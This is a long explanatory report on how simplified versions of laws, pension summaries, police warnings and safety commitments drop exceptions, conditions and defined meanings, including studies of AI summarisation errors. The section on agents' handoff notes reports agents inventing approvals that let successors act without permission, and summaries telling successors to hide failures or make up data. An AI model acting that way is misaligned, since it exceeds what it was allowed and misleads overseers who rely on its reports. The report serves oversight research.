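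Most of the corrections were retrospective. Inland Revenue's *Rewrite Advisory Panel amendments* gives the start of the 2008–09 income year as the usual date from which they apply. Parliament restored the old meaning as though the rewritten words had never differed from it. This keeps the law stable, but a taxpayer who relied on the published text could turn out to have been wrong at the time, unless the amendment protects people who had already filed their returns. New Zealand gave people an easy way to report an error, which Texas did not, but like Australia it preferred the old meaning to the new words.

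AI simplifications of laws and policies almost never replace the original in this way, so a court is unlikely to enforce one as law. These rewrites are still useful as evidence about drafting, because experts who spent years on them and meant to keep the meaning changed it in ways that took other experts to find.

### When a summary and its source exist side by side

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) requires American employers that run pension plans to give their staff a summary plan description, an understandable account of a plan whose full terms are in a separate legal document. In *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011), the Supreme Court had to decide what happens when the summary and the plan disagree.

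CIGNA, an insurance company, changed its pension plan in 1998. The old plan paid retired employees a yearly pension based on salary and length of service. Under the new plan, CIGNA opened an account for each employee with the value of the pension already earned, and added between 3% and 8.5% of salary each year, plus interest. According to *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara*, a law firm alert from Miller & Chevalier, CIGNA guaranteed that each employee would receive at retirement either the benefit already earned by 1 January 1998 or the amount in the account, whichever was greater.

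CIGNA told its staff that the new plan was "an overall improvement in retirement benefits", according to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*. It did not explain that the plan moved the risk of falling interest rates on to them. The danger is hard to see from the guarantee alone, so here is a simplified case with invented figures:

1. By 1998 an employee has earned a pension of $10,000 a year. At the interest rates of the time, such a pension costs $100,000 to buy, and CIGNA puts that sum into the account.
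2. Over the next few years, contributions and interest bring the account to $115,000.
3. Interest rates meanwhile fall, and the price of a $10,000 pension rises to $120,000. The account will now buy only about $9,580 a year.
4. The guarantee applies, and the employee retires on $10,000 a year.

CIGNA has kept its promise that nobody would get less than they had earned by 1998, but the employee's later years of work have added nothing to the pension. Pension lawyers call this "wear away". The guarantee was true, but CIGNA's account of it was seriously incomplete, and the district court found that the company had intentionally misled its employees.

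That court ordered CIGNA to pay employees what they had earned under the old plan plus what they earned under the new one. It relied on a section of ERISA that lets people recover benefits due "under the terms of the plan". The federal government's lawyer supported the employees, arguing that a summary's contents are themselves terms of the plan. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that employers use the summaries to inform people about a plan, and that nothing in a summary becomes one of the plan's terms.

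The Court relied partly on the wording of ERISA and on the fact that the employer sets a plan's terms while an administrator describes them. ThinkAdvisor's *CIGNA Wins Big in Supreme Court* (2011) reported that the Court also worried that binding summaries would stop being simple. An administrator who knew that every sentence could become an obligation would probably copy the lawyers' version, with all its conditions, leaving employees without a simpler text.

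Lower courts had mostly taken the opposite view. According to Miller & Chevalier, they usually enforced the summary when it conflicted with the plan, because employees read the summary. They did so even when the summary contained a disclaimer that the plan would prevail. This is a fair argument, since the employer words the summary and can check it against the plan, while an employee who has to check it gains little from having it. The Supreme Court's prediction about lawyers taking over the summaries is plausible, but it was only a prediction. Employers had been writing summaries under the stricter rule for years, and comparing summaries written under different courts' rules might have tested it.

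The employees eventually won. The Supreme Court pointed to another section of ERISA, which allows "appropriate equitable relief", meaning remedies that judges developed to prevent unfairness. These include rewriting a contract to undo a fraud. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but called this part of the opinion "blatant dictum", meaning that the Court didn't need it to decide the case. Lower courts followed it anyway. In *Amara v. CIGNA Corp* (2014), the Second Circuit upheld an order to rewrite the plan to match what CIGNA had told its employees. CIGNA objected that this treated the summary as part of the plan. According to PLANSPONSOR's *2nd Circuit Agrees with Reformation of CIGNA Cash Balance Plan*, the court answered that CIGNA's statements served as evidence of fraud, not as terms of the plan.

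The distinction mattered to the 25,000 class members mainly because it changed what they had to prove. If the summary had counted as part of the plan, an employee would only have had to show what it promised. After the Supreme Court's decision, employees had to show actual harm and meet the conditions for an equitable remedy, but they did not always have to show that they had read and relied on the summary. The Court noted that an inaccurate summary could harm even an employee who never opened it, since colleagues who read an accurate one might have passed on the bad news at work. The same is true of a published safety framework, because few members of the public will read it and most depend on those who do.

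### A chatbot that contradicted its own link

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, sets out both the chatbot's answer and the airline's policy. The chatbot answered that a customer who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's page on the subject. According to that page, the policy did not apply to requests made after travel was complete.

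Moffatt booked flights in both directions for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction on 17 November, well within the 90-day limit. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had also supplied the link.

Air Canada argued to the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He applied the ordinary Canadian law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and had carelessly made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

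The argument over reasonable reliance is the most useful part of the decision for anyone who reads AI summaries. The chatbot's incorrect answer included a link to the correct text on Air Canada's website, but Rivers held that the link made no difference. The airline could not explain why its webpage was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

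Rivers did not hold that the chatbot had changed Air Canada's policy. As in *Amara*, the original text still determined the policy, and the organisation that had issued the misleading version paid for the difference. But the decision comes from a tribunal that handles small claims, and it does not bind the courts. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but never supplied them, and a better-prepared airline might have had a defence. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case does not show that a language model made the error.

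In May 2025, a Georgia court expected much more of the reader in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a gun-rights group's complaint in a lawsuit, and received a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The real complaint did not mention Walters. He sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. One of the court's reasons was that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the summary as fact, because OpenAI warned its users about errors and the journalist could check the complaint.

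Together, the two decisions suggest that a reader has a better claim when the party bound by a text also issues the simplification. Air Canada was describing its own policy, which it could be expected to know, whereas OpenAI was offering a general tool that people may use on any document. The harm also differed. Moffatt believed the chatbot and spent money, while Walters sued over damage to reputation, although the only person who read the summary did not believe it for long. A warning and a link to the source seem to protect the maker of a general tool more than they protect a company explaining its own terms.

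The remedies in these cases compensate a person whom someone else misled, such as Moffatt, but most overseers are in a different position. Suppose a regulator's office uses a general AI tool to condense a developer's safety framework, and the summary omits an exception that the developer later relies on. The developer has misrepresented nothing, since its own document contains the exception, and the toolmaker has probably warned users to check the output. The framework governs, as the plan did in *Amara*, and unlike Moffatt, the regulator has no money to claim back. If the regulator overlooks a breach, the loss falls on members of the public who read neither the framework nor the summary, and these remedies do little for them.

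### When the law asks whether a paraphrase conveys enough

In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the US Supreme Court required police to give a suspect in custody four warnings before questioning, including one about the right to a lawyer. The Court specified what the warnings must convey but not their wording, so police forces across the country wrote their own versions. In *Florida v. Powell* (2010), the Court decided whether one of these paraphrases was good enough.

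Police in Tampa, Florida, arrested Kevin Powell in August 2004 after finding a handgun. They read him their standard rights form, and he signed it and admitted owning the gun, which was a crime because of an earlier conviction. Powell later argued that his confession was inadmissible because the form had not explained his right to have a lawyer present during questioning. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) used a different form, which both sides could compare with Tampa's.

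| Text | Lawyer before questioning | Lawyer during questioning |
|---|---|---|
| *Miranda* | "the right to consult with a lawyer" | "to have the lawyer with him during interrogation" |
| Tampa form | "the right to talk to a lawyer before answering any of our questions" | no separate statement, but "any of these rights at any time you want during this interview" |
| FBI form | the right to talk to a lawyer "before we ask you any questions" | "the right to have a lawyer with you during questioning" |

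The Florida Supreme Court sided with Powell. It reasoned that the form suggested a suspect could consult a lawyer only before questioning began, and that the general sentence at the end could not correct this, because "a right that has never been expressed cannot be reiterated".

The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, applied a test from earlier cases, under which judges should decide whether a warning reasonably conveyed the suspect's rights, rather than examine it "as if construing a will or defining the terms of an easement". She thought that two sentences in the Tampa form together met this test. The first let a suspect talk to a lawyer before answering "any" question, and therefore before each one, and the second let the suspect use that right "at any time" during the interview. Ginsburg considered it unlikely that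 a suspect would conclude that the lawyer had to stay outside, because the suspect would then have to imagine leaving the room between questions to get advice.

The majority accepted that the form could have been clearer and praised the FBI's warning as exemplary, but declined to make the FBI's wording compulsory. Powell had argued that approving the form would tempt police to write vaguer warnings in the hope that suspects would give up rights they had not understood. Ginsburg, agreeing with the federal government, answered that police have their own reasons to be clear, since a court may exclude a confession that follows a vague warning. Police do have that incentive, but it weakens each time a court approves a vague form.

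Justice Stevens read the same sentences differently in his dissent, and Justice Breyer joined his discussion of the warning. The form mentioned a right to talk to a lawyer "before answering any of our questions". Its closing sentence allowed Powell to use "these rights" at any time, but the only right to a lawyer it listed was the one before questioning. Stevens argued that an intelligent suspect could reasonably conclude that he had only one chance to get advice. He wrote that the warning, read naturally, "entirely omitted an essential element of a suspect's rights", and he believed the Court had never approved such a warning before.

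Stevens also addressed the two precedents that Ginsburg relied on. In *California v. Prysock*, the police had told the suspect that he could have a lawyer present during questioning, and they had put no time limit on the right to a free one. In *Duckworth v. Eagan*, they had stated the full right but added a confusing remark that a lawyer would be appointed "if and when you go to court". Stevens thought a complete statement with a confusing addition was different from an incomplete one. Several appeal courts had drawn a similar line. Some accepted a bare reference to a right to a lawyer, since it contained no misleading limit. But at least one court that took this flexible approach had described wording close to Tampa's as affirmatively misleading.

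Both opinions assume that a warning fails if it wholly omits the right to have a lawyer present. They disagree about whether a reader can infer that right by combining two sentences that do not state it. The same problem will arise in almost any short version of a commitment. For example, an AI summary might state that a developer tests its models "before release" and that its safeguards "apply throughout development". A generous reader could infer that testing continues during training, but a stricter one would not.

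The justices decided the question by reasoning about what a suspect would think, and neither opinion relied on a test with readers. Ginsburg noted that Powell's trial testimony seemed to show that he understood the right, but she gave it no weight. Stevens thought the testimony proved nothing about how Powell had understood the form. A test would not have been hard to design. A researcher could read the Tampa form to one group and the FBI form to another, then ask both whether someone who has already answered three questions may have a lawyer sit in for the fourth. If many more people in the Tampa group said no, Stevens would have had the better account of what the form conveyed.

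Even then, the majority might not have changed its mind, because "reasonably conveyed" is a legal minimum. Courts throw out confessions when the warning falls below it, so judges have reason to set it low when a higher standard would mean losing reliable evidence of a crime. Someone choosing a form for future use has no such reason. The FBI's version states both parts of the right in two short sentences, so a police force that adopted it would have a warning almost as simple as its old one.

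## What do AI models leave out or alter when they simplify?

AI models make many of the mistakes that the drafters of Rule 56 and the Texas Tax Code made. They drop exceptions and conditions, widen claims, change how firmly a text binds, read defined terms in their everyday sense and add content the source doesn't support. Missing content is the most common problem in several sets of AI summaries that people have checked, and it persists in newer models, though outright invention seems to have become rarer. Few researchers have tested AI simplifications of commitments directly, so some of the evidence comes from science abstracts, medical notes and the notes that AI agents write for themselves.

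Governments already use AI to simplify law. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) reports that one US state claims to have eliminated a third of its legal code with AI. Hariri and Ho tested models on labour law questions, using a dataset that teams of lawyers update every year. The models were helpful for preliminary research but far less accurate than promoters had promised for tools that do the whole job.

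### Lost exceptions

An exception is easy to cut because the sentence still reads well without it. Take an invented rule on inheritance:

- **Source:** "A will decides who receives the estate, except that a child under 18 always receives a share."
- **Simplification:** "A will decides who receives the estate."

The short version is right for most families and wrong for exactly the families that the exception protects.

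*From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) counted such losses in explanations of Vietnamese law. Le chose 60 difficult articles, 20 each from the Penal Code, the Civil Code and the Land Law, and asked four models to explain each one to a layperson with a practical example. Each model explained every article twice, producing 120 explanations. Two law students from a team of five labelled the errors in every explanation, using nine categories. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

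| Error | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted exception or limitation | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Omitted core condition, subject, right or obligation | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Misinterpreted legal term | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 |
| Oversimplification | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Invented content | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 |
| Missed cross-reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal contradiction | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
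| Irrelevant example | 4 | 13 | 18 | 22 |
| Example with a wrong legal conclusion | 29 | 39 | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 168 | 196 | 141 | 89 |

Most of the counts differ widely between models, but all four omitted exceptions at a similar rate, averaging one for every five or six explanations. Le calls Grok-1 the safest because it made the fewest errors and never omitted a core element. It still left out exceptions about as often as the others, so switching models would not have helped a reader who needed the exceptions.

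The students also scored each explanation for accuracy. Claude 3 Opus got the highest average, 4.71 out of 5, although it made the most errors, so these scores would have been a poor basis for an office's choice of tool. Le picked articles with many exceptions and conditions, so error rates for ordinary provisions are probably lower, but practising lawyers might have found errors that the students missed.

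A model can also keep an exception but apply it to the wrong thing. *When Less is More* (2026), a study of models that compress a text and then reconstruct it, gives an example in which "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" became "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny." A checker who only looked for the word "except" would miss this error. Larger models kept the gist better but were less sensitive to relations such as which thing an exception applies to.

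### Lost conditions and thresholds

A condition may disappear with a single phrase, as in this invented clause from a lease:

- **Source:** "The tenant may sublet if the landlord agrees in writing."
- **Simplification:** "The tenant may sublet if the landlord agrees."

AI models can alter thresholds just as easily. For *Automatic Simplification of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Descriptions*, Vehomäki and Kaski (2026) had GPT-4o simplify 40 entries from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. In one, the model rounded the version number 4.3000000025 to 4.3. If the number marks the last vulnerable version, as such numbers often do, an administrator running version 4.3000000010 would wrongly conclude that the software was safe.

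Twelve people with some expertise in cybersecurity judged whether each of the 40 simplifications was easier to understand than the original and whether it preserved the meaning. To pass, a simplification needed more than 80% agreement on both points and no disagreement. Five passed. The other 35 were not necessarily wrong, since a simplification could fail because one expert found it no easier to understand. But Vehomäki and Kaski name preserving meaning as the biggest difficulty.

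The simplifications averaged 55 words, compared with 44 for the originals, but they contained fewer of the specific technical names that an automatic tool looked for (1.65 per entry, compared with 2.6). Readers therefore can't assume that a longer version has kept the details.

GPT-4o also returned nothing for some sentences, including one stating that an attack works only if the victim opens a malicious file. Vehomäki and Kaski suspect that the model's safety guardrails blocked these sentences, and they restored the originals before the experts saw the texts. A service without this check might have published the warning without the condition.

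A model can also keep the conditions but combine them wrongly. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), which tests how well models turn legal text into formal rules, describes outputs that joined conditions with "and" where the law had "or". A duty on companies with high revenue or many users would then apply only to companies with both.

*LegalSim-PT* (Scalercio, Finatto and Paes, 2026) reports much better results. It used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to build a collection of simplified Brazilian legal documents. The originals averaged 628 words and the simplifications 204, and the evaluations found no sign of significant content loss. But automatic filters had already discarded 56% of the 2.2 million pairs of originals and simplifications. One filter removed simplifications whose overall meaning strayed too far from the original, but it could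 miss the loss of a single condition, because a document can lose one and still be very similar to its source overall. Volunteers then rated only a few dozen of the remaining pairs.

### Widened scope

A simplification widens a claim when it drops the words that limit whom or what it covers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts, including an abstract about the diabetes drug dulaglutide.

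- **Source:** At either of two weekly doses, the drug "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" among young people with type 2 diabetes.
- **Summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B:** Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving glycaemic control in young people with type 2 diabetes.

The simplification omits the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period, and adds the word "safe", which is not in the paper's conclusion. Simplification could distort a safety commitment in the same way by changing "we found no dangerous capabilities in the March tests" to "the model has no dangerous capabilities".

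Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it made a claim about a whole category without saying how many members it covered, if it was in the present tense, or if it recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had such conclusions. When the researchers simply asked for a summary of each abstract, the number was 89 with LLaMA 3.3 70B, 65 with ChatGPT-4o, 46 with DeepSeek, 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 with Claude 2. For full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times higher in three AI systems' summaries than in summaries that experts had written for doctors.

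Some of these changes would not mislead readers. Changing "was" to "is" counts as an overgeneralisation here, though many readers would take both to mean the same thing. The experts were also writing for other experts, and a university press office might well have exaggerated more than they did.

Most models produced more generalised conclusions when the prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies", and the odds of one nearly doubled overall. DeepSeek went from 46 generalised summaries to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 31 to 24. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced the odds. They were 76% lower at the lowest temperature than at a typical one, but people who use a chatbot's ordinary web page often can't change this setting.

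Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on models from 2026, but there is some indirect evidence that qualifiers are still disappearing. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may", "might" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. This is consistent with AI editing that removes cautious wording, but researchers' own writing habits may also have changed.

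### Shifted obligation strength

Simplifications sometimes turn a description into advice, as in another pair from Peters and Chin-Yee:

- **Source:** The findings matter to doctors and support "the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention".
- **Summary by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:** For people who already have cardiovascular disease, the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

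In plain summaries of 200 abstracts, each of the four older models added a recommendation three to six times and removed one four to ten times. Both changes were much rarer than widened scope, but abstracts contain few instructions, so the figures are weak evidence of how models treat a text full of them.

A weakened duty can look almost identical to the original. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of whether models notice discrepancies in legal texts, pairs the rule that contractors "must comply with local zoning laws" with a version in which they "must make reasonable efforts to comply". Both say "must", but a contractor who tried to comply and failed would break the first rule and might not break the second. The weaker version was created for the test, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't show that models make such changes when they simplify.

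The one recorded case of a model strengthening a legal rule comes from the work on formal rules. The source permitted closing a complaint once the consumer consented, but the model's version required closing it. This happened with an early prompt and did not recur after the researchers improved the prompt.

Some words of obligation may be more at risk than others. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, counted them in AI and human writing. The figures here are averages from a collection of narratives and a collection of answers to questions, per 10,000 words:

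| Expression | AI writing | Human writing |
|---|---|---|
| must | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| need to | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| should | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| have to | 1.7 | 5.3 |

Hart and colleagues compared general writing and did not give the models texts to simplify, so their results don't show that a simplification will keep "must" and lose "should". A model that seldom uses "should" in general writing may still copy it from a source. The pattern also depends on the genre. In student essays, the AI used "need to" 0.3 times per 10,000 words and the students 7.7 times, the opposite of the difference in the table.

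### Everyday meanings for defined terms

Contracts often give a familiar word a special meaning and define it in only one place. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names in Exhibit A. A simplification could change its meaning merely by using the ordinary word:

- **Source:** The distributor must report unauthorised use of the Trademarks.
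- **Simplification:** The distributor must report anyone who misuses the company's trademarks.

If a rival starts using a confusingly similar name that is not in Exhibit A, the contract does not require the distributor to report it, but a reader of the simplification would think it does. GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, made the same mistake when given the clause without the definition, but answered correctly when given both.

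Wu and Xiao measured how often this happens by inventing vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and asking multiple-choice questions about them. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra, a stronger OpenAI model, gave wrong answers to 36.5% of questions about common words with a new meaning, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense. Common words with new meanings therefore caused far more errors than the unfamiliar jargon that an overseer may worry about most.

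A short explanation based on the source cut GPT-6 Astra's overall error rate on these questions from 18.2% to 1.8%. Explanations from general knowledge provided little overall benefit. When DeepSeek V4 Flash explained each term without seeing the source, it corrected 86 answers but introduced errors in 79 others. Tools that add a glossary to a legal text can therefore mislead readers, because the entries may give the ordinary meanings that the contract was written to exclude.

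Real contracts were harder: across 1,500 questions, adding the contract's definition corrected 163 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 320 errors but also turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some of the apparent errors may reflect faults in the test, since AI models wrote most of the questions and answers. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, chosen mainly because two checking models had disagreed about them, and found 14 invalid or without enough support in the source. The experiments tested answers to questions rather than simplifications, but they show that a model can misread a term, which is one way a simplification can go wrong.

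### Ignored cross-references

A cross-reference sends the reader to another provision that may change the meaning of the first. In this invented example, clause 14 requires six months' notice:

- **Source:** "Subject to clause 14, the tenant may end the lease at any time."
- **Simplification:** "The tenant may end the lease at any time."

Le's raters recorded no missed cross-references in 480 explanations, which is hard to interpret. The prompt contained the article to explain, so a model that needed another article would have had to recall it from training. It would be surprising if four models always did. Perhaps few of the articles depended on others, or the raters put such failures in a different category.

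Many AI tools give the model only the passages that a search picks out of a long document. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, those passages included the definition the model needed only 29% to 44% of the time. Definitions can also contain cross-references, and the answer to one question depended on a redacted exhibit. No model could have simplified that provision correctly, but a good simplification would have mentioned the missing exhibit.

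### Added content

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, describe an audit of three commercial scribes. Two of them produced notes of telephone consultations that recorded a physical examination, which nobody can carry out by telephone. The scribes had rewritten what the patient said as something the doctor had observed. An invented case shows how little has to change:

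- **Source:** "The patient says her ankle is swollen."
- **Note:** "On examination, the ankle is swollen."

The same change in a summary of a safety framework would present a developer's claim as a finding. "The company reports that its safeguards passed the test" would become "the safeguards passed the test", and a regulator might see no need to ask who ran the test.

AI models also invent content when they explain legal text. Le's raters found 71 pieces of invented content, 28 of them from Grok-1, which otherwise made the fewest errors. Grok-1 tended to invent details in its practical examples. Lay readers may rely on the example more than on the rule, so an invented detail in an example could do as much harm as one in the explanation itself.

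### False permissions in agents' notes

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task. When the record of its work grows too long for the model to process, the agent writes a summary and the software discards most of the record. A successor, usually the same model, then continues from the summary. These handoff summaries often include commitments, such as which actions need approval and who has given it.

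In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked whether such summaries contain rules that the record does not support. In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and later withdrew his approval. The agent wrote in its summary that he "approved but added a condition", namely that a maintenance window had to open first. Chu ran the successor from this summary four times, and it renamed the folder in two of those runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the successor never renamed the folder.

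| Unsupported content | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction | 1.2% of summaries | 2.4% |
| An authorisation | 0.1% | 1.3% |

These are probably underestimates, because the two AI readers that confirmed each error read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. Both models are small and the tasks were artificial, so a frontier model in an office could do better or worse.

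Rates this low matter more when software acts on every summary than when someone reads a single summary for interest. Suppose a long project passes through 50 handoffs, each with a 1.3% chance of a false authorisation. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.987⁵⁰, or about 48%. The successor also has nothing to check the summary against, because the software has discarded the record.

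In Chu's main tests on new tasks, successors given a summary containing a false authorisation acted without permission in 11 to 16 of every 60 runs. They never did so when given the full record instead. The evidence on invented restrictions is much weaker. In Chu's planned test, removing the false restriction did not significantly reduce needless requests for approval, and a follow-up found only a fragile effect.

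According to Chu, OpenAI reported related problems while training its own models. Some handoff summaries included instructions for the successor to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of summaries from one model and 0.27% from another, and says better grading during training later lowered the rate.

### Likely causes

The best-tested explanation is that models drift towards what is typical. Wu and Xiao's results show this for defined terms, because errors were most frequent where a common meaning competed with the special one. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) also supports this explanation. When GPT-5 mini revised people's essays, it changed the meaning more than human revision did, and in much the same direction from one essay to the next, even when the instructions asked for minimal edits. Models may drop exceptions for a similar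 reason, since general rules are more common in ordinary writing than rules with all their exceptions attached, but none of these experiments tested that explanation.

The most obvious explanation for omissions is pressure to be brief and readable, but this too is mostly conjecture. Le suggests that GPT-4o oversimplified because its training favours concise and neutral answers, but did not test this by varying the training. Some results don't fit the explanation. The vulnerability descriptions lost detail even though they grew longer, and in Le's study, 253 members of the public rated Grok-1 the most readable of the four models, yet it also made the fewest errors.

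Peters and Chin-Yee propose a related cause, which is that developers train models partly on people's ratings, and raters may prefer confident, broad statements. *Generics in science communication* (2026) gives this some support. Its participants rated hedged conclusions as less credible and impactful than plain general ones, but they also rated past-tense conclusions as more credible than general ones in the present tense. Raters' preferences might therefore explain why models drop "might" better than why they change "was" to "is".

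A model also seldom has information about what the reader wants to do with the text. Le asked for an explanation for a layperson but didn't specify whether that person wanted to claim an inheritance or contest a will. Readers with these goals would need to know about different exceptions. Neither Le nor Peters and Chin-Yee compared prompts with and without the reader's task, so it is unclear whether naming it would reduce omissions.

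Chu replaced a vague sentence in the agents' original instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one explaining that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request say so. The share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on one set of tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on another, while requests for necessary approvals barely changed. Telling agents specifically where obligations come from seems to help more than asking them in general terms to be accurate.

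Training on good examples may help as well. *Decode the Law* (Rabbani, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents SIMPLE-LAW, a collection of more than 6,000 legal passages paired with simplified versions. Small open models trained on it produced better and more factually consistent simplifications than models that relied on the prompt alone, as measured by automatic scores, including one that detects invented content (hallucinations). That score could easily miss an omitted exception, because an omission leaves nothing in the text to detect.

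### Have newer models improved?

It is unclear whether newer models simplify more faithfully, because nobody seems to have run the same simplification test on successive models up to late 2026. In Peters and Chin-Yee's results, which end in March 2025, newer models mostly did worse. On medical abstracts, LLaMA 2 70B produced 51 generalised summaries out of 100, and its successor LLaMA 3.3 70B produced 89. But ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI system they tested, produced fewer than ChatGPT-4o, 41 compared with 65.

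AI models appear to make things up less often than they used to. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about research papers without any hallucination or distortion. Two smaller models from the same companies made nine such errors between them. All four models still left things out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most.

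The best models also follow a definition when given one. In another of Wu and Xiao's tests, the prompt gave a word a new meaning, and GPT-6 Astra applied it in 99.8% of 1,244 cases. For such a model, the main danger with defined terms is probably that the tool built around it never supplies the definition, although on the contract questions, supplying it was not always enough.

Omission remains the main complaint in medicine, where people have examined AI summaries most closely. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes from 2024 and 2025 in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. They also describe a newer audit in which 31.3% of 565 notes had at least one confirmed failure, most often missing or incorrect information about allergies and medication. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) still describes omission as the most common failure in AI summaries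 of patient records.

Human writers also omit and alter information, so they are an imperfect standard. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way, and in the collection with the most discrepancies, more than half of the notes were missing facts. Clinicians also removed uncertainty, for instance by recording "I think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis. Some of the omissions were surely deliberate, since a useful note is shorter than a conversation.

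The pattern is different when a model has to edit a document and keep the rest intact. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that, over repeated edits, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage from weaker models such as GPT-4o, but only 22% to 27% of the damage from Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Most of the remaining damage from the Claude models was content they had changed incorrectly. The two results are compatible, because a summary has to leave something out and an edited document does not. But they call for different checks, since a page count may reveal a missing section but not an altered deadline.

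## How can one measure whether a simplification kept the meaning?

Many automatic methods compare a simplification with its source text, but none reliably measures whether an overseer would learn what someone has to do. The simplest methods count shared words, while the most detailed ones split the source into separate claims, conditions and exceptions and look for each in the simplification. The detailed methods are better at finding omissions but have still missed most of them in tests so far. Any method that produces a single score also depends on someone's judgement about how much each kind of loss matters.

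Two invented paraphrases of SB 53's publication duty show how the methods differ:

- **Version A:** "If a large frontier developer makes a material change to its safety framework, it must prominently publish the new version and a justification within a month."
- **Version B:** "If a large frontier developer makes a modification to its frontier AI framework, it must clearly and conspicuously publish the modified framework within 30 days."

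Version A is slightly vague in three places. Its reader might accept a framework that a developer changed on 1 March and published on 1 April, one day late. Version B stays close to the Act's wording but omits "material" and the justification. If a developer deleted a testing requirement and published the new framework without explanation, a reader of version B would conclude that the developer had complied. Version A is clearly better for an overseer, because its reader would correctly find a breach in that case.

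### Word overlap

The oldest measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words or short runs of words that two texts share. Researchers normally compare a simplification with a version that a person wrote, but they can also compare it with the source.

In version B, 23 of the 25 words (92%) also occur in the Act's clause, compared with 17 of 26 (65%) in version A. Word overlap therefore gives a higher score to the version that would mislead an overseer more, because it penalises plain synonyms and does not account for the importance of what is missing. It can detect a text that strays from the subject or omits most of its source. But if someone changed "shall" to "may" in the clause, 36 of the 37 words would still match, even though the developer would no longer have any duty.

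### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word or a text, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. BERTScore compares embeddings word by word, and SBERT compares whole sentences. Both can give version A credit for writing "change" where the Act has "modification".

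This tolerance is a weakness in legal texts, where near-synonyms can have different legal effects. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, give the example of "automobile" and "vehicle" in Quebec law. A bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, because an automobile cannot run on human power. If a simplification changed "automobile" to "vehicle" in an insurance policy, the policy would seem to cover bicycles, but the original and simplified sentences would probably still have very similar embeddings.

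### Entailment checks

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Several tools use models that estimate entailment between sentences. They usually test a simplification's faithfulness by checking whether the source entails it.

A perfect test of this kind would catch only one of the two faults in version B. It would flag the missing word "material", because the Act does not entail that a developer must publish after every modification. But it would not detect that the justification is missing, because a duty to publish a framework and a justification includes a duty to publish the framework.

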